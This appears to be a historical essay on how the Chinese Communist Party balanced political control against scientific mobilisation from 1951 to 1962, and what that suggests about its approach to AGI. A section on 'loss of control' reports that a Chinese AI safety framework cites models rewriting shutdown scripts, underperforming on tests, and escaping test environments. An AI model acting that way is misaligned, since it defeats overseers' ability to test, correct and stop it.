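# How the Chinese Communist Party has traded control for strategic technology, and what the precedents suggest about AGI

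## The Party's means of control and the question about AGI

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949 and directs its state, army and courts. For most of that time its leaders have pursued strategic technology, meaning technology they regard as decisive for national security or national power. They sought nuclear weapons and satellites under Mao Zedong, computing and biotechnology under Deng Xiaoping, and more recently the internet, digital money and artificial intelligence (AI). They have also wanted control, meaning the power to decide what people may say, who may hold which post, how people may organise and where money may go. The two aims often conflict. A physicist who can design a bomb may have studied in an enemy country, and people can call for protests over the same network that researchers use to share papers.

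AI has revived the conflict between the Party's desire for control and its desire for strategic technology. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Chinese officials want AI used deeply throughout the economy, in a form they can monitor and steer. In a September 2026 article, translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI a strategic technology, asked for nationwide mobilisation to develop it and made security the baseline requirement. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen put the threat to political, institutional and ideological security at the top of a list of six major risks, because hostile people could use AI to fabricate political rumours cheaply and in bulk.

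Writers who use the Party's history to forecast China's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) have reached opposite conclusions. Some expect the Party's desire for control to slow China's pursuit of AGI, while others expect the leadership to mobilise for it as it did for the atomic bomb.

The leadership's appetite for technology predates AI. Greer (2024), in *Xi Jinping's Plan to Save China Through Science*, traces it to a view of history endorsed by Xi Jinping, Party leader since 2012, in which new technologies arrive in bursts, the countries that master a burst first take a disproportionate share of wealth and power, and another burst is now beginning. Xi told Chinese scientists in 2016 that China had repeatedly missed such moments and had sunk from a world power to a country that others could bully. In 2024 Greer found that Xi ranked AI no higher than materials science, plant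 breeding, quantum computing and several other fields. Two years later, Chen called AI the main arena of global technological competition. Greer has doubts about the history and calls the strategy a gamble. But even if the history is wrong, leaders who blame a century of humiliation on missed technology have a reason to tolerate people they distrust.

New technology can also strengthen the Party's control. In *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School describes how cameras, commercial data and computerised surveillance gave officials a far closer view of society. So the Party may want a technology partly because it strengthens control, but also fear what private users could do with it.

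### AGI in English and in Chinese

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary somewhat. In an interview with Kuo in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University, loosely defined it as the ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has spoken of AI that performs more than 80% of human capabilities, which is a lower bar. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, distinguishes believing that AGI is possible from believing that it is near. The case for very large investment depends on expecting AGI within years rather than decades.

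The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), literally "general artificial intelligence". Pei Wang proposed it for the concept that his colleague, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, popularised in English as AGI in the early 2000s. But *tongyong* also means "general-purpose", so an official who uses the phrase may mean a machine that equals a human mind, or only a system such as a chatbot, which handles many tasks rather than just one.

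The difference matters because the phrase has reached high-level documents. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that early plans, including the national AI plan of 2017, seldom mentioned general systems. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's leading committee, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A couple of months later, an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, referred to the meeting and contrasted general AI with specialised AI. ChinaTalk takes this contrast as a sign that the leadership meant something fairly ordinary. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 contains half a sentence about exploring paths to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and readers of the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* had the same argument over the translation.

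Hannas and Chang think the argument over the two terms is a distraction. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that the writers use the terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* likewise treats the official documents since 2017 as one continuous commitment. This is good evidence of what researchers and company founders mean, but weaker evidence of what officials mean. In one funding round, the industry ministry listed the term alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The phrase's use in a state document shows interest in general AI systems, but only the surrounding text and the funding can show whether the drafters expect human-level machines soon.

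### Four kinds of control and the bodies that exercise them

The Party works through organisations inside or beside state institutions. Ministries, universities, research institutes and state companies each have a Party committee, whose secretary often outranks the nominal head or holds both jobs. Chen Yixin signed the September article with his title as secretary of the ministry's Party committee before his title as minister. Many private firms also have Party organisations, usually with less say over the business.

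Control over ideas covers what people may publicly believe, teach and publish. According to The Ideas Letter, the constitution sets the outer limit by forbidding anyone to contest socialism, Marxism-Leninism, Party rule or the "people's democratic dictatorship", together known as the Four Cardinal Principles. Within that limit, the Party's Propaganda Department supervises the press, publishing and political education, and in the Mao years it also supervised science. *Theory Attached to Practice* (Wang 2018), a history of Chinese science policy, records that in 1952 the propaganda chief told the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the main state research body, to put applications first. In late 1954 the department's science division sent people to question physicists about a possible atomic bomb. The harshest method of control was the criticism session in the workplace. Senior scientists confessed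 to their past wrong views, colleagues and former students then denounced them, and fear of denunciation pushed everyone to confess more fully.

The Party controls people by deciding who gets which post and who learns which secret. Its Organization Department manages senior appointments, and Party committees handle those lower down. They rely on the personnel file, a dossier on a person's background and politics that follows them from school through each job, and on political vetting, which checks a person's family, past, foreign ties and views before they take a sensitive post. For decades the work unit, or *danwei*, tied people to a workplace, and household registration tied them to a town or village. Market reforms loosened both. Officials remain closely controlled because their careers depend on measurable targets set from above, although The Ideas Letter adds that patronage, corruption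 and falsified figures let them get around the targets.

The Party also controls organisations and money. It has consistently refused to allow any form of independent organising, and the security services enforce this. Its relationship with companies is closer to a bargain. Firms need officials for licences, credit and a clear reading of the rules, while officials need firms for growth and jobs in their district. The Party has more power in this bargain. In 2020, for example, the authorities suspended the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group, and Jack Ma, the founder of its affiliate Alibaba, dropped out of public view for years.

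Controlling the flow of information means controlling the channels that messages travel through, regardless of their content. The best-known instrument is the Great Firewall, which blocks or disrupts traffic between users in China and forbidden foreign sites. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also the office of a Party commission. It also regulates AI. Services for the public must pass a government security review and register before launch. Baidu, a search company, demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023, then waited months for the Cyberspace Administration to finish its rules and grant a licence. The authorities also collect information from the public. Under "grid management", they divide neighbourhoods into small blocks and monitor each through cameras, police databases and residents' committees to learn of grievances before they turn into protests.

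The four means of control are worth distinguishing because the Party can loosen one while holding another. It can leave a scientist's opinions alone but deny them a post, or let a company grow rich while Party censors remove what the company's users write. None of the four is complete. Chinese users find ways around the firewall, and scandals over food safety or miscarriages of justice still cause national uproar. The bodies involved also do not always agree, and "the Party" often means whichever of them prevailed.

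### Two ways of losing control

Discussions of AI in China use "loss of control" in two senses. In the political sense, the Party loses control of society, and people say, organise or pay for things that it can no longer prevent. In the technical sense, humans lose control of an AI system, which keeps acting against the wishes of its makers and users. If a chatbot writes a thousand different leaflets for a dissident who asks for them, the Party has a political problem even though the system has worked correctly. If an AI system disables its own off switch, that is a technical loss of control even if the Party owns the system.

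Chinese authorities worry about both political security and the loss of human control over AI, and they published on both in September 2026. Chen's article, which lists political security first, appeared a day before the Cyberspace Administration released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The committee sees signs that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether the technology's pace and direction could move beyond human foresight and control. It refers to reports of models that rewrote shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and broke out of test environments into real outside systems. The framework is guidance and has no legal force.

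This concern is fairly recent in official texts. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds the first explicit scenario in the framework's original version of September 2024, whose drafters could not rule out an AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the 2025 version called for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. In July 2026, Xi asked in his keynote speech to the World AI Conference how humans should get along with thinking machines, and said that AI should "always remain under human control". Bequelin's view that Chinese political thinking treats AI as an instrument rather than an uncontrollable force therefore needs some qualification.

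The Party's past dealings with technology are directly relevant only to political loss of control. Warheads, microblogs and bitcoin have no aims of their own, and the Party worried about the people who built and used them, and for what purpose. Some of the same instruments could also help against a technical failure. A regulator that can keep a chatbot off the market until it passes a review can, in principle, hold back a dangerous system. But the Party's decades of deleting posts and vetting physicists provide very little evidence about whether engineers could stop an AI that resists shutdown.

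### What a precedent can establish

A precedent's value as evidence depends on the claim. The easiest claim to support is that something is possible, because a single case is enough to prove it. If the Party once gave its most secret weapon to scientists it distrusted, then distrust alone does not rule out such an arrangement. That case would not show how often the Party would do the same again.

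Showing that the Party has a habit requires several cases, chosen fairly. Triumphs like the bomb are easier to remember than projects that a political campaign ruined, so a list made from memory will lean towards mobilisation, while one made by someone who studies censorship will probably lean the other way. The Party's leaders have also differed. Mao presided over campaigns that killed tens of millions of people and put ideology above science. Deng, in power from 1978, treated technology as a productive force in its own right. Xi shares much of Deng's faith in technology but has rebuilt many of the controls that Deng's reforms weakened.

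Claims about cause are the hardest to establish. The decision to build the bomb, for instance, fits the hypothesis that the Party relaxes its grip on scientists when it feels a foreign threat. The day before the leaders met to decide, according to Wang, Premier Zhou Enlai briefed two scientists on American nuclear threats since the Korean War. But when Mao announced the decision, he spoke of uranium deposits, trained people and Soviet help, and any of these may have mattered as much. Looking for other differences in cases that came out differently helps somewhat, but with fewer than ten cases in over seventy years, it can only suggest an answer.

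### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1949 | The Party takes power and founds the People's Republic; CAS opens in the same year |
| 1951–58 | Political campaigns reach the scientists, and the leadership spares some of those it needs |
| 1955–70 | Mao launches the bomb project on 15 January 1955; China tests a nuclear weapon in 1964 and orbits a satellite in 1970 |
| 1950s onward | Scientists who trained abroad come home to senior posts and to political vetting |
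| 1966–76 | Mao's Cultural Revolution closes schools and universities and brings persecution to scientists |
| 1978–86 | Deng puts science at the centre of modernisation, and in 1986 approves the 863 Program, a high-technology research plan that gives experts authority |
| 1989 | The army crushes the Tiananmen protests; the leadership resolves to detect discontent earlier |
| Late 1990s to early 2000s | The state builds the Great Firewall while Chinese internet companies grow behind it |
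| 2009–13 | The microblogging service Weibo grows quickly, until the authorities discipline its most popular users in 2013 |
| 2012 | Xi Jinping becomes Party leader |
| 2013–21 | Regulators restrict cryptocurrency and finally ban all trading in it, while the central bank develops a digital yuan |
| 2023 | The Politburo first calls for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* |

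## Exempting scientists from political campaigns, 1951 to 1958

Between 1951 and 1958 the Party tried both exemption and liberalisation with its scientists, and neither lasted long. An exemption leaves a political campaign in force but spares a group that the state needs. These campaigns required every workplace to find and punish people with the wrong views or background, and exempting physicists did not protect historians. Liberalisation changes the rule for everyone. If the leadership decides that geneticists may teach what they like, a geneticist no longer needs a protector unless the leadership reverses its decision.

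### Thought Remolding

The Thought Remolding campaign began in the autumn of 1951, during the Korean War. It aimed to turn intellectuals, a label that covered scientists and engineers as well as writers and professors, into loyal servants of the new state. Wang (2015), in *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War*, traces the campaign partly to professors who resisted the government's plan to turn most universities into narrow technical colleges. Scientists faced an extra problem because many senior ones had earned their degrees in the United States, which Chinese troops were now fighting, and Party propagandists treated their belief in "science for science's sake" as an enemy import.

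Zhu Kezhen, a Harvard-trained meteorologist and a vice president of CAS, kept a diary of what followed. At a session in January 1952, critics told senior botanists that their catalogue of the plants of Hebei province was useless and that they had neglected the windbreak forests of the northeast. Zhu had to confess to "worshipping America". In Shanghai, the CAS chemist Liu Dawei, his wife and two workers killed themselves. In April, Zhu learned that his friend Wu Youxun, a physicist and fellow vice president, had bought a rope to hang himself. Zhu tried to dissuade him by arguing that the Party only wanted to scratch people's faces, and that it aimed to unite them rather than destroy them.

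Zhu was probably right about the aim. The Party wanted useful and obedient scientists, and the suicides alarmed its leaders enough that they eased the campaign at CAS. This was the first relief for scientists, but it did not extend to the universities, as Wang notes.

The Party risked losing such people, though it had few of them, because in 1952 its leaders did not think they needed them much. A popular saying in the Party was to rely on the workers for production and on Soviet experts for technology. When the nuclear physicist Qian Sanqiang came back from the Soviet Union in 1953 and urged a deputy minister to start work on semiconductors, the deputy minister saw no rush. China had not yet mastered vacuum tubes, he said, and by the time it had, it could request semiconductors from the Soviets. Fu Ying, a leading chemist who had come home from the United States in 1950, could do no research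 for his first four years back.

### Zhou Enlai's speech of January 1956

By 1956 the leadership had secretly decided to build an atomic bomb, and it needed scientists more than before. On 14 January that year, Premier Zhou told a conference of senior officials that Chinese science was very backward and that the country could not solve many of its complex technical problems without Soviet experts. He also declared that the vast majority of intellectuals already belonged to the working class. The label mattered because the Party sorted people by class, and a "bourgeois" scientist was a natural target for the next campaign.

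Zhou proposed giving scientists better treatment and more say in research, but the Party would stay in charge. The Chinese text of the speech, 周 (1956), *关于知识分子问题的报告* ("Report on the Question of Intellectuals"), opens with the purpose of the conference, which was to strengthen the Party's leadership over intellectuals and over scientific and cultural work as a whole.

Mao spoke six days later and was less generous to intellectuals. He estimated that 30 to 40% were progressive, a similar share were in the middle, and 10 to 20% were laggards who could still be converted. He did not call them working class. He defended them largely on technical grounds. Some officials at the conference had said that they had spent their lives making revolution and could do without intellectuals. Mao called this "not very smart". He said that aircraft now flew faster than sound at 18,000 metres and that "we crude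 types" could not build one.

This kind of argument can persuade officials who have no sympathy for the people it protects. That made it valuable in a party where, by Wang's account, even Mao's limited case met fierce resistance. But it protects people only while they are useful. At the same conference, Mao called for training large numbers of new intellectuals, whom the Party would presumably trust more and who would make the old ones somewhat easier to replace.

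### The Hundred Flowers and the return of genetics

In May 1956 Mao announced a policy of letting "a hundred flowers bloom" in the arts and "a hundred schools of thought contend" in science. Later that month Lu Dingyi, the propaganda chief, applied the policy to research, saying that natural science had no class character and so it was wrong to call one theory in biology socialist and another capitalist. Lu's statement was a liberalisation because it covered any scientist and any theory, whether or not the state had a use for them.

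Geneticists had the most to gain from exemption. The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected the genetics of Gregor Mendel and Thomas Hunt Morgan, and held that plants could inherit traits their parents had acquired from the environment. His followers called the doctrine Michurinist biology, after the plant breeder Ivan Michurin. It reached China in 1948 and gained a state-backed monopoly in 1952, according to Schneider's *Michurinist Biology in the People's Republic of China, 1948-1956* (2012).

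That same year the government removed Le Tianyu, the doctrine's most notorious Chinese advocate, as head of a CAS workshop on genetic breeding because he had treated Western-trained scientists unusually harshly. This was a very small concession to the geneticists, who still could not pass on their knowledge. Part of the complaint against Le was that he had carried out the Soviet programme badly, and the government promoted Michurinist biology even harder after removing him.

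The change came in August 1956, at a meeting of the two schools in Qingdao. In *The influence of Lysenkoism on China's genetics*, Long (1993) credits Mao with prompting it. The geneticist C. C. Li, in a talk printed in the *Maize Genetics Cooperation Newsletter* (2012), said the plan was to "just talk about genetics". He added that several prominent geneticists and the leader of the Lysenkoists stayed away, and that he did not know why.

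The Party reduced Michurinist biology to equal standing with Western genetics, so researchers could work in either tradition, but it did not declare Western genetics correct. Even this limited change gave geneticists more than an exemption could have, since nobody had to prove that a particular geneticist was indispensable. It did not protect them from punishment on other grounds, though. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, a history of the doctrine and its spread abroad, records that Chinese geneticists were persecuted again soon after 1956, along with other scientists.

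### The criticism of spring 1957, and whether it was a trap

In the spring of 1957 the Party invited non-members to criticise its officials, as part of a "rectification" drive to correct the officials' behaviour. Vidal (2016), in *The 1957-1958 Anti-Rightist Campaign in China*, stresses that intellectuals spoke up only after the authorities had pressed them to. Some leading scientists had by then called for independence in research, teaching and even politics. In June the leadership turned on its critics and labelled them "rightists", meaning enemies of socialism. On 5 July Guo Moruo, the president of CAS, denounced scientists who wanted "absolute personal freedom in scientific research" in a speech that the Propaganda Department had drafted.

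Historians disagree about whether Mao intended this from the start. SCMP's *How Mao ensnared a nation* presents the Hundred Flowers as a trap. In this account, Mao became frightened in 1956, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin and Hungarians rose against Soviet domination, and then manoeuvred China's intellectuals into exposing themselves. The newspaper draws on biographies and witnesses' memoirs, and gives 1956 only as a best guess.

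By the final weeks the invitation to speak was indeed a trap, and the evidence for this is firmer. In a secret directive of 8 June, *Muster Our Forces to Repulse the Rightists' Wild Attacks*, Mao (1957) told the Party that about fifteen days of "free airing of views" would be enough in universities and provincial offices. He was already describing the critics as reactionaries and the airing as a battle. Meanwhile Peng Zhen, the mayor of Beijing and a senior Party secretary, was carrying out a policy of "luring the snakes out of their holes".

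None of this shows that a trap existed in 1956. The political scientist Chung Yen-lin describes the policy of luring snakes in *彭真在1957年整風、「反右派」運動中的角色與作為* (鍾, 2014), but concludes that Mao first planned the rectification as a reform of the Party itself and added the attack on rightists later. The CIA report *The Failure of the Chinese Communist Liberalization Program* similarly treats the opening as a real but failed attempt to enlist educated people outside the Party.

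Mao's remarks of January 1956 are also evidence against a long-planned trap. He was speaking to Party officials, many of whom disliked intellectuals, so he had little reason to use praise for scientists as bait. His speech of March 1957 is weaker evidence. He called intellectuals "workers of intellectual labor", but he could also have flattered them to trap them. When the Party published that speech in 1964, it replaced the phrase with a passage on the intellectuals' bourgeois nature.

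Mao probably meant to loosen control, disliked what he heard, and then kept the invitation open a little longer to identify more of his critics. Whether he had been sincere hardly mattered to a scientist who had spoken, because the general permission to speak was withdrawn for everyone, and by then the Party had a record of what each person had said.

### Zhang Jinfu's appeal

The Party leadership did not spare scientists at first. The CCP Central Committee's *Circular by the CCP CC on criticizing core members of the Rightist* (1957), dated 9 July, called for counterattacks on rightists among scientists. In a speech that day, Mao granted that natural science in itself had no class character but said that the people who studied and used it did, so a biologist could be a class enemy whatever theory of heredity he held.

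As the campaign spread, Zhang Jinfu, the Party secretary of CAS, went to Mao and asked him to protect the scientists, an appeal Wang calls bold. Zhang argued that China had very few accomplished scientists and could not spare them. He did not argue that the campaign was unjust or that scientists had a right to criticise the Party. Mao approved, and the Central Committee issued an order on how to conduct the struggle in the natural sciences. Zhang's recollections (张, 1989) confirm that the Academy protected scientists with the Party centre's approval.

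Huang Yong (黃, 2008), in *「右派」文學中的自然科學家* ("Natural Scientists in 'Rightist' Literature"), quotes the order. Officials were to treat natural scientists differently from social scientists. They were to see scientists and technical staff with major achievements safely through the campaign, except in a few cases too serious to let pass. Huang also reproduces an account of the tactics by the historian Gao Hua:

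- Officials could hold criticism sessions against some scientists but were to go easy on them.
- They could keep a case out of the newspapers, or allow only minor coverage, so that the state could still use the person later.
- With the most important scientists, they were to talk privately and hold no criticism session.
- They were to leave alone scientists with a rightist past from before 1949 who had said little or nothing hostile in the spring.

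In the social sciences, by contrast, officials were to proceed freely and struggle "deeply and thoroughly". So a historian could lose their career over a remark that would earn an eminent chemist only a quiet talk. The rule about newspapers was also practical, because officials would have found it awkward to put a scientist denounced in the national press in charge of a laboratory.

By the official count, the campaign labelled 552,877 people as rightists. Vidal points out that this leaves out relatives who suffered for the connection and people whom the authorities punished under other labels. Estimates of all the victims start at about 1 million and commonly run to 3 million. Punishments ranged from pay cuts and dismissal to exile in the countryside, labour camps and prison.

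At CAS institutions in Beijing, the campaign condemned 167 people, eleven of whom held the rank of professor or associate professor. Nine members of the Academy's academic divisions, the country's scientific elite, were labeled rightists and lost their membership.

These figures do not show how many people Zhang saved, because nobody knows how many the Academy would have labeled rightists without him. Huang finds that the campaign condemned a far smaller share of natural scientists than of scholars in the humanities and social sciences. But the campaign mainly targeted those scholars, and natural scientists may have said less that offended officials. Universities offer a better comparison because their scientists had much the same training as the Academy's but less protection. According to Wang, the university scientists fared worse.

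One of them was Shu Xingbei, a physicist at Shandong University who had studied in the United States, Germany and Britain. He had taught Tsung-Dao Lee, who shared the Nobel Prize in physics that year. Shu came from a landlord family, had worked for the Nationalist military during the war with Japan, and openly disliked political campaigns. The authorities classed him as an extreme rightist and sent him to build a reservoir, where he nearly starved. From 1961 he cleaned toilets and washed laboratory glassware at a medical college. Huang writes that his "reform" lasted 22 years in all. The order was supposed to protect scientists of Shu's ability, but ability did not help much without a patron willing to vouch for him.

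The Party reviewed the verdicts only after Mao's death. In 1978 it removed the rightist label from everyone who still carried it, and it later corrected nearly all of the official cases, but it did not give up the right to run another such campaign. It never offered a full rehabilitation, and it still maintained that the campaign had been necessary. Vidal says this was partly because Deng Xiaoping, by then the dominant leader, had been a key figure in the repression.

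### What the purge cost

In the preface to a history of the campaign, the writer Shao Yanxiang (邵) compares some 530,000 rightists with an estimated 5 million intellectuals in China at the time, a ratio of about one to ten. The comparison is rough because many of the victims were officials and office employees. Still, China had so few educated people that the loss was likely to have a noticeable effect.

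Zeng and Eisenman (2018), in *The price of persecution*, compared county-level data on the scale of the Anti-Rightist Campaign in 1957–58 with education and economic output decades later. Counties where the campaign had persecuted a larger percentage of people had less educated populations and weaker economies until at least 2000. Zeng and Eisenman conclude that the campaign caused the economic damage by destroying already scarce human capital, meaning the skills and knowledge of the workforce. *The long-run impact of China's Anti-Rightist Campaign*, a thesis from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, also finds a negative correlation in county data, and traces much of the harm to the persecution of schoolteachers.

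The explanation is plausible, because a county that loses its teachers will educate its children badly, and those children will later teach others. But correlations between counties cannot fully establish the cause. A county whose leaders hunted rightists more zealously may have had other troubles. For example, officials frightened by the purge may have followed Mao's next campaign more recklessly and taken too much grain from the peasants, which could partly explain the poverty.

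The findings are also mainly about local economies and ordinary educated people, most of whom had no chance of an exemption, rather than the scientists whom Zhang protected. Sparing a few hundred leading researchers might save a weapons programme and still leave hundreds of counties short of teachers. County output would also not reflect some of the damage to science, such as the caution of people who kept their posts. The sociologist Cao Cong, whom Huang quotes, thinks that most intellectuals learned from 1957 to stay silent and obey, and withdrew into their specialisms.

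### The "white experts" of 1958

Specialism itself soon became an offence. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a drive to industrialise at extreme speed by mobilising the whole population. The Party by then distinguished being "red", or politically committed, from being "expert", or technically skilled, and its ideal was to be both. A "white expert" had the skill but not the commitment. In a sub-campaign called "Planting Red Flags and Pulling White Flags", activists targeted scientists who pursued theory detached from practice or who worked without guidance from Mao and the Party.

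The protection scientists received in 1957 did little to help them in this drive. The Central Committee had told officials how to handle scientists in the struggle against rightists, but this campaign involved a different charge. A theorist who had said nothing in the spring of 1957 and had gone back to his equations could now be attacked for working on them. Huang notes that the drive hit intellectuals who had kept their jobs through the previous year, and left them fearful.

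Zhang and his colleagues had to start again with new arguments. In 1958 the Academy and several universities won approval for a project to synthesise bovine insulin, the kind of basic research that the activists were denouncing. Its backers appealed to national prestige, a strong argument in the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. They also spoke of socialist cooperation between institutions and cited Friedrich Engels.

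Such defences had to be repeated because the attacks recurred. Hu Huakai (胡, 2020), in *破而不立,欲速不达*, identifies three waves of criticism of "bourgeois" ideas in natural science, in the early 1950s, the late 1950s and the Cultural Revolution. The Central Committee tried to stop this criticism in 1956 and again in 1961, with limited effect. Zhang's exemption had lasted about a year, and the next wave came within about two years of the 1956 order, which covered all of science.

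## Mobilising scientists for the bomb, the missile and the satellite

While activists hunted rightists and "white experts" in the universities, the Party was building nuclear weapons with scientists of much the same background. It did so through mobilisation, in which the top leadership orders people, money and materials to be concentrated on one state goal. The official name for the result since 1999 has been "Two Bombs, One Satellite", where the two bombs are the nuclear weapon and the missile.

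The programme succeeded even though the Party gave up only limited control. Scientists gained authority over technical questions and, for some years, protection from attacks on their class background and interest in theory. The leadership still set goals, deadlines and budgets, and chose who filled senior posts. It also tightened its control of information because the work was secret.

### The decision of 15 January 1955

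In August 1954, shortly before watching a Soviet nuclear test, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, asked the physicist Qian Sanqiang how China should build an atomic bomb. Qian told him to start with an experimental reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, because China could train people on them. That same year, Nikita Khrushchev turned down China's first request for help with a bomb.

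Mao chaired the deciding meeting on 15 January 1955. According to Wang, Mao told Qian and the geologist Li Siguang that the leaders were like elementary school pupils who had come for a lesson. The leaders passed around a piece of uranium, and laughed when Qian put it in his pocket and set off a Geiger counter by walking past. Mao then decided to go ahead, with or without Soviet help. The scene comes from Qian's own recollection years later, so it may flatter the scientists a little. At the end of the month, Zhou Enlai told the State Council, China's cabinet, that the country needed to "master atomic energy" and would catch up with Soviet assistance (*Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting*, 1955).

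American nuclear threats were one motive, but Mao did not expect a war soon. In January 1956 he thought China might well have twelve years of peace in which to industrialise. That May he told other leaders that a country that did not want to be bullied had to have "this thing". So the Party apparently did not need an emergency to turn to its distrusted physicists. It did so partly out of fear and partly for prestige and long-term deterrence.

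### The Twelve-Year Plan and the fight over basic research

The Twelve-Year Science Plan (1956–1967) turned the decision into a programme of work. A Soviet adviser to CAS had proposed national planning in January 1955, and leading Chinese scientists asked for it that June. In 1956 about 1,000 scientists suggested problems for the plan, and some 600 specialists then lived in a Beijing hotel for four or five months to assemble it.

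Qian Xuesen, a rocket expert newly back from the United States, headed the drafting group. He successfully argued that China should put missiles before aircraft, pointing out that a missile flies only once, so it makes lower demands on materials and is quicker to build. Although he had recently advised the US Air Force, he largely settled a question that was as much about military strategy as engineering.

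The scientists did less well on basic research, which seeks understanding without a particular use in mind. Officials and Soviet advisers wanted "tasks" to "lead disciplines", so that a field's support would depend on its use to the state. In March 1956 several physicists complained that the Soviet adviser Boris Lazarenko had left basic science out of his framework of fifty projects. Lazarenko complained in turn that the Chinese draft provided for the various disciplines but missed the key problems. Scientists also wanted the plan's slogan to mention laying a solid foundation, but officials cut the phrase as too diffuse.

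Zhou intervened for the physicists. When administrators briefed him on the 55 practical tasks, he asked what would happen to the disciplines that none of the tasks could advance. The planners then added a 56th task, on basic theoretical problems in the natural sciences, and later a 57th, on scientific information. Giving basic theory one task out of 57 was a modest concession, although CAS also drew up its own plan covering all the major fields.

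In the early 1950s Qian Sanqiang set up a theoretical group at his physics institute, and the group was controversial during Thought Remolding. He later said that all its members became leaders of the atomic and hydrogen bomb projects. Qian had an interest in saying so, but if he was even roughly right, the Party would have lost some of its best weapons designers had it enforced its views on useful science more strictly.

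The plan was also an instrument of control. Mao said in March 1957 that the Party could "exercise leadership in science through planning", and the plan let it direct research without understanding much physics. The leadership used the plan to concentrate resources, singling out the bomb, missiles, radio electronics, automation, semiconductors and computers for emergency measures. New institutes opened in these fields within the year. Only three years earlier, a deputy minister had told Qian that there was no rush on semiconductors. In November 1956 Zhou passed on an instruction from Mao to slow the general build-up of the defence industry but start work on the atomic bomb, missiles, remote control and long-range aircraft.

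### Soviet aid and its withdrawal

At first China used the plan largely as a list of what to request from Moscow. About 700 Soviet specialists reviewed it in 1957 and wrote some 1,200 pages of comments. In October that year the Soviet Union promised China a prototype atomic bomb and the related technical data. According to Wang, Khrushchev wanted Mao's support in his own power struggle and in the international communist movement.

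In a letter dated 20 June 1959, Moscow told Beijing that it would not deliver the prototype atomic bomb it had promised. Reed (2008), in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*, writes that the Great Leap Forward and a rude reception in Beijing had led Khrushchev to think Mao was unstable. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, puts more weight on Mao's apparent willingness to accept a nuclear war that killed half of humanity if socialism won. The Chinese called their first device 596, after the year and month of the letter.

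Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran both the weapons programmes and national science policy, told Mao in July 1960 that Soviet officials were stalling, making excuses or not answering, even on matters covered by signed agreements. In his *Report by Nie Rongzhen to Mao Zedong Regarding Science and Technology* (1960), he argued that the pressure might become a driving force. He recalled that when a Nationalist general had withheld the Communist army's funds, the army had learned to feed itself. Zhou Enlai's instructions, in *Some Remarks by Zhou Enlai on a Report by Nie Rongzhen* (1960), were calmer. He wrote that China should still ask for what the agreements promised, but not press. It should give experts a warm send-off when their terms ended and, if others wanted to leave early, ask them once to stay.

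The withdrawal strengthened the position of Chinese scientists. In the early 1950s officials had expected to request advanced technology from the Soviet Union, but after 1959 they had to get it from people like Qian. According to Wang, this change raised the scientists' political as well as professional standing.

### The dispute over cost and the Fourteen Points

The Great Leap Forward had meanwhile caused a famine in which at least 30 million people starved. In 1961 and 1962 senior officials argued over whether the country could afford to keep developing the weapons. Zhao writes that opposition was widespread because the programme drew on the whole nation's resources and industry.

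Nie defended it partly on economic grounds. According to *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy* (1999), the need to overcome this opposition led him to make the most sophisticated attempt yet to tie weapons work to civilian industry. His staff gave Mao a Japanese analysis of military production and economic policy, or a summary of it, and Mao wrote comments on it on 16 July 1961. On the same day, the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee (1961) issued a decision on strengthening the atomic energy industry. Technical problems also grounded every newly built J-6 fighter from 1959 to 1964, which made missiles and nuclear weapons look more attractive and probably helped Nie.

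The Great Leap had also damaged the weapons work directly. It was a different kind of mobilisation, which spread effort across the whole population and treated specialists with suspicion. In the missile programme, Nie recalled, "everyone wanted to go into space, with their own rocket models." Some participants believed the mass effort had produced breakthroughs that would otherwise have been impossible, but Nie thought it had backfired in many ways.

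In 1961 he supervised a new directive on science policy, known as the Fourteen Points. The third point kept the Party's slogan that theory must be attached to practice, but gave it a much broader meaning. Researchers could take their topics from the development of their own discipline as well as from production. The directive also stated that someone had to study exploratory subjects with no foreseeable use if they deepened people's understanding of the world, although activists had denounced scientists for this kind of work three years earlier.

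The Fourteen Points liberalised science in general, but Wang traces them to Nie's concern for "advanced technologies", a code phrase for the nuclear and missile programmes. Researchers with no connection to weapons therefore benefited from a policy that the leadership had approved largely for the sake of weapons. By 1963 CAS felt safe enough to include basic research in its regulations, at 15 to 20% of its work.

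Zhou and Vice Premier Chen Yi went further at a conference on science and technology in Guangzhou in February 1962, declaring that scientists and other intellectuals were no longer bourgeois and belonged to the working class. Zhou had said nearly the same in January 1956, and the Anti-Rightist Campaign had followed within eighteen months. His need to repeat it suggests that the first declaration had given intellectuals little protection. The second did not offer much more, because Mao still considered them bourgeois.

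### The central commission

In November 1962 the leadership ended the argument over cost by creating the Central Special Commission to finish the bomb. Zhou directed it, and the other fourteen members were seven vice premiers and seven ministers.

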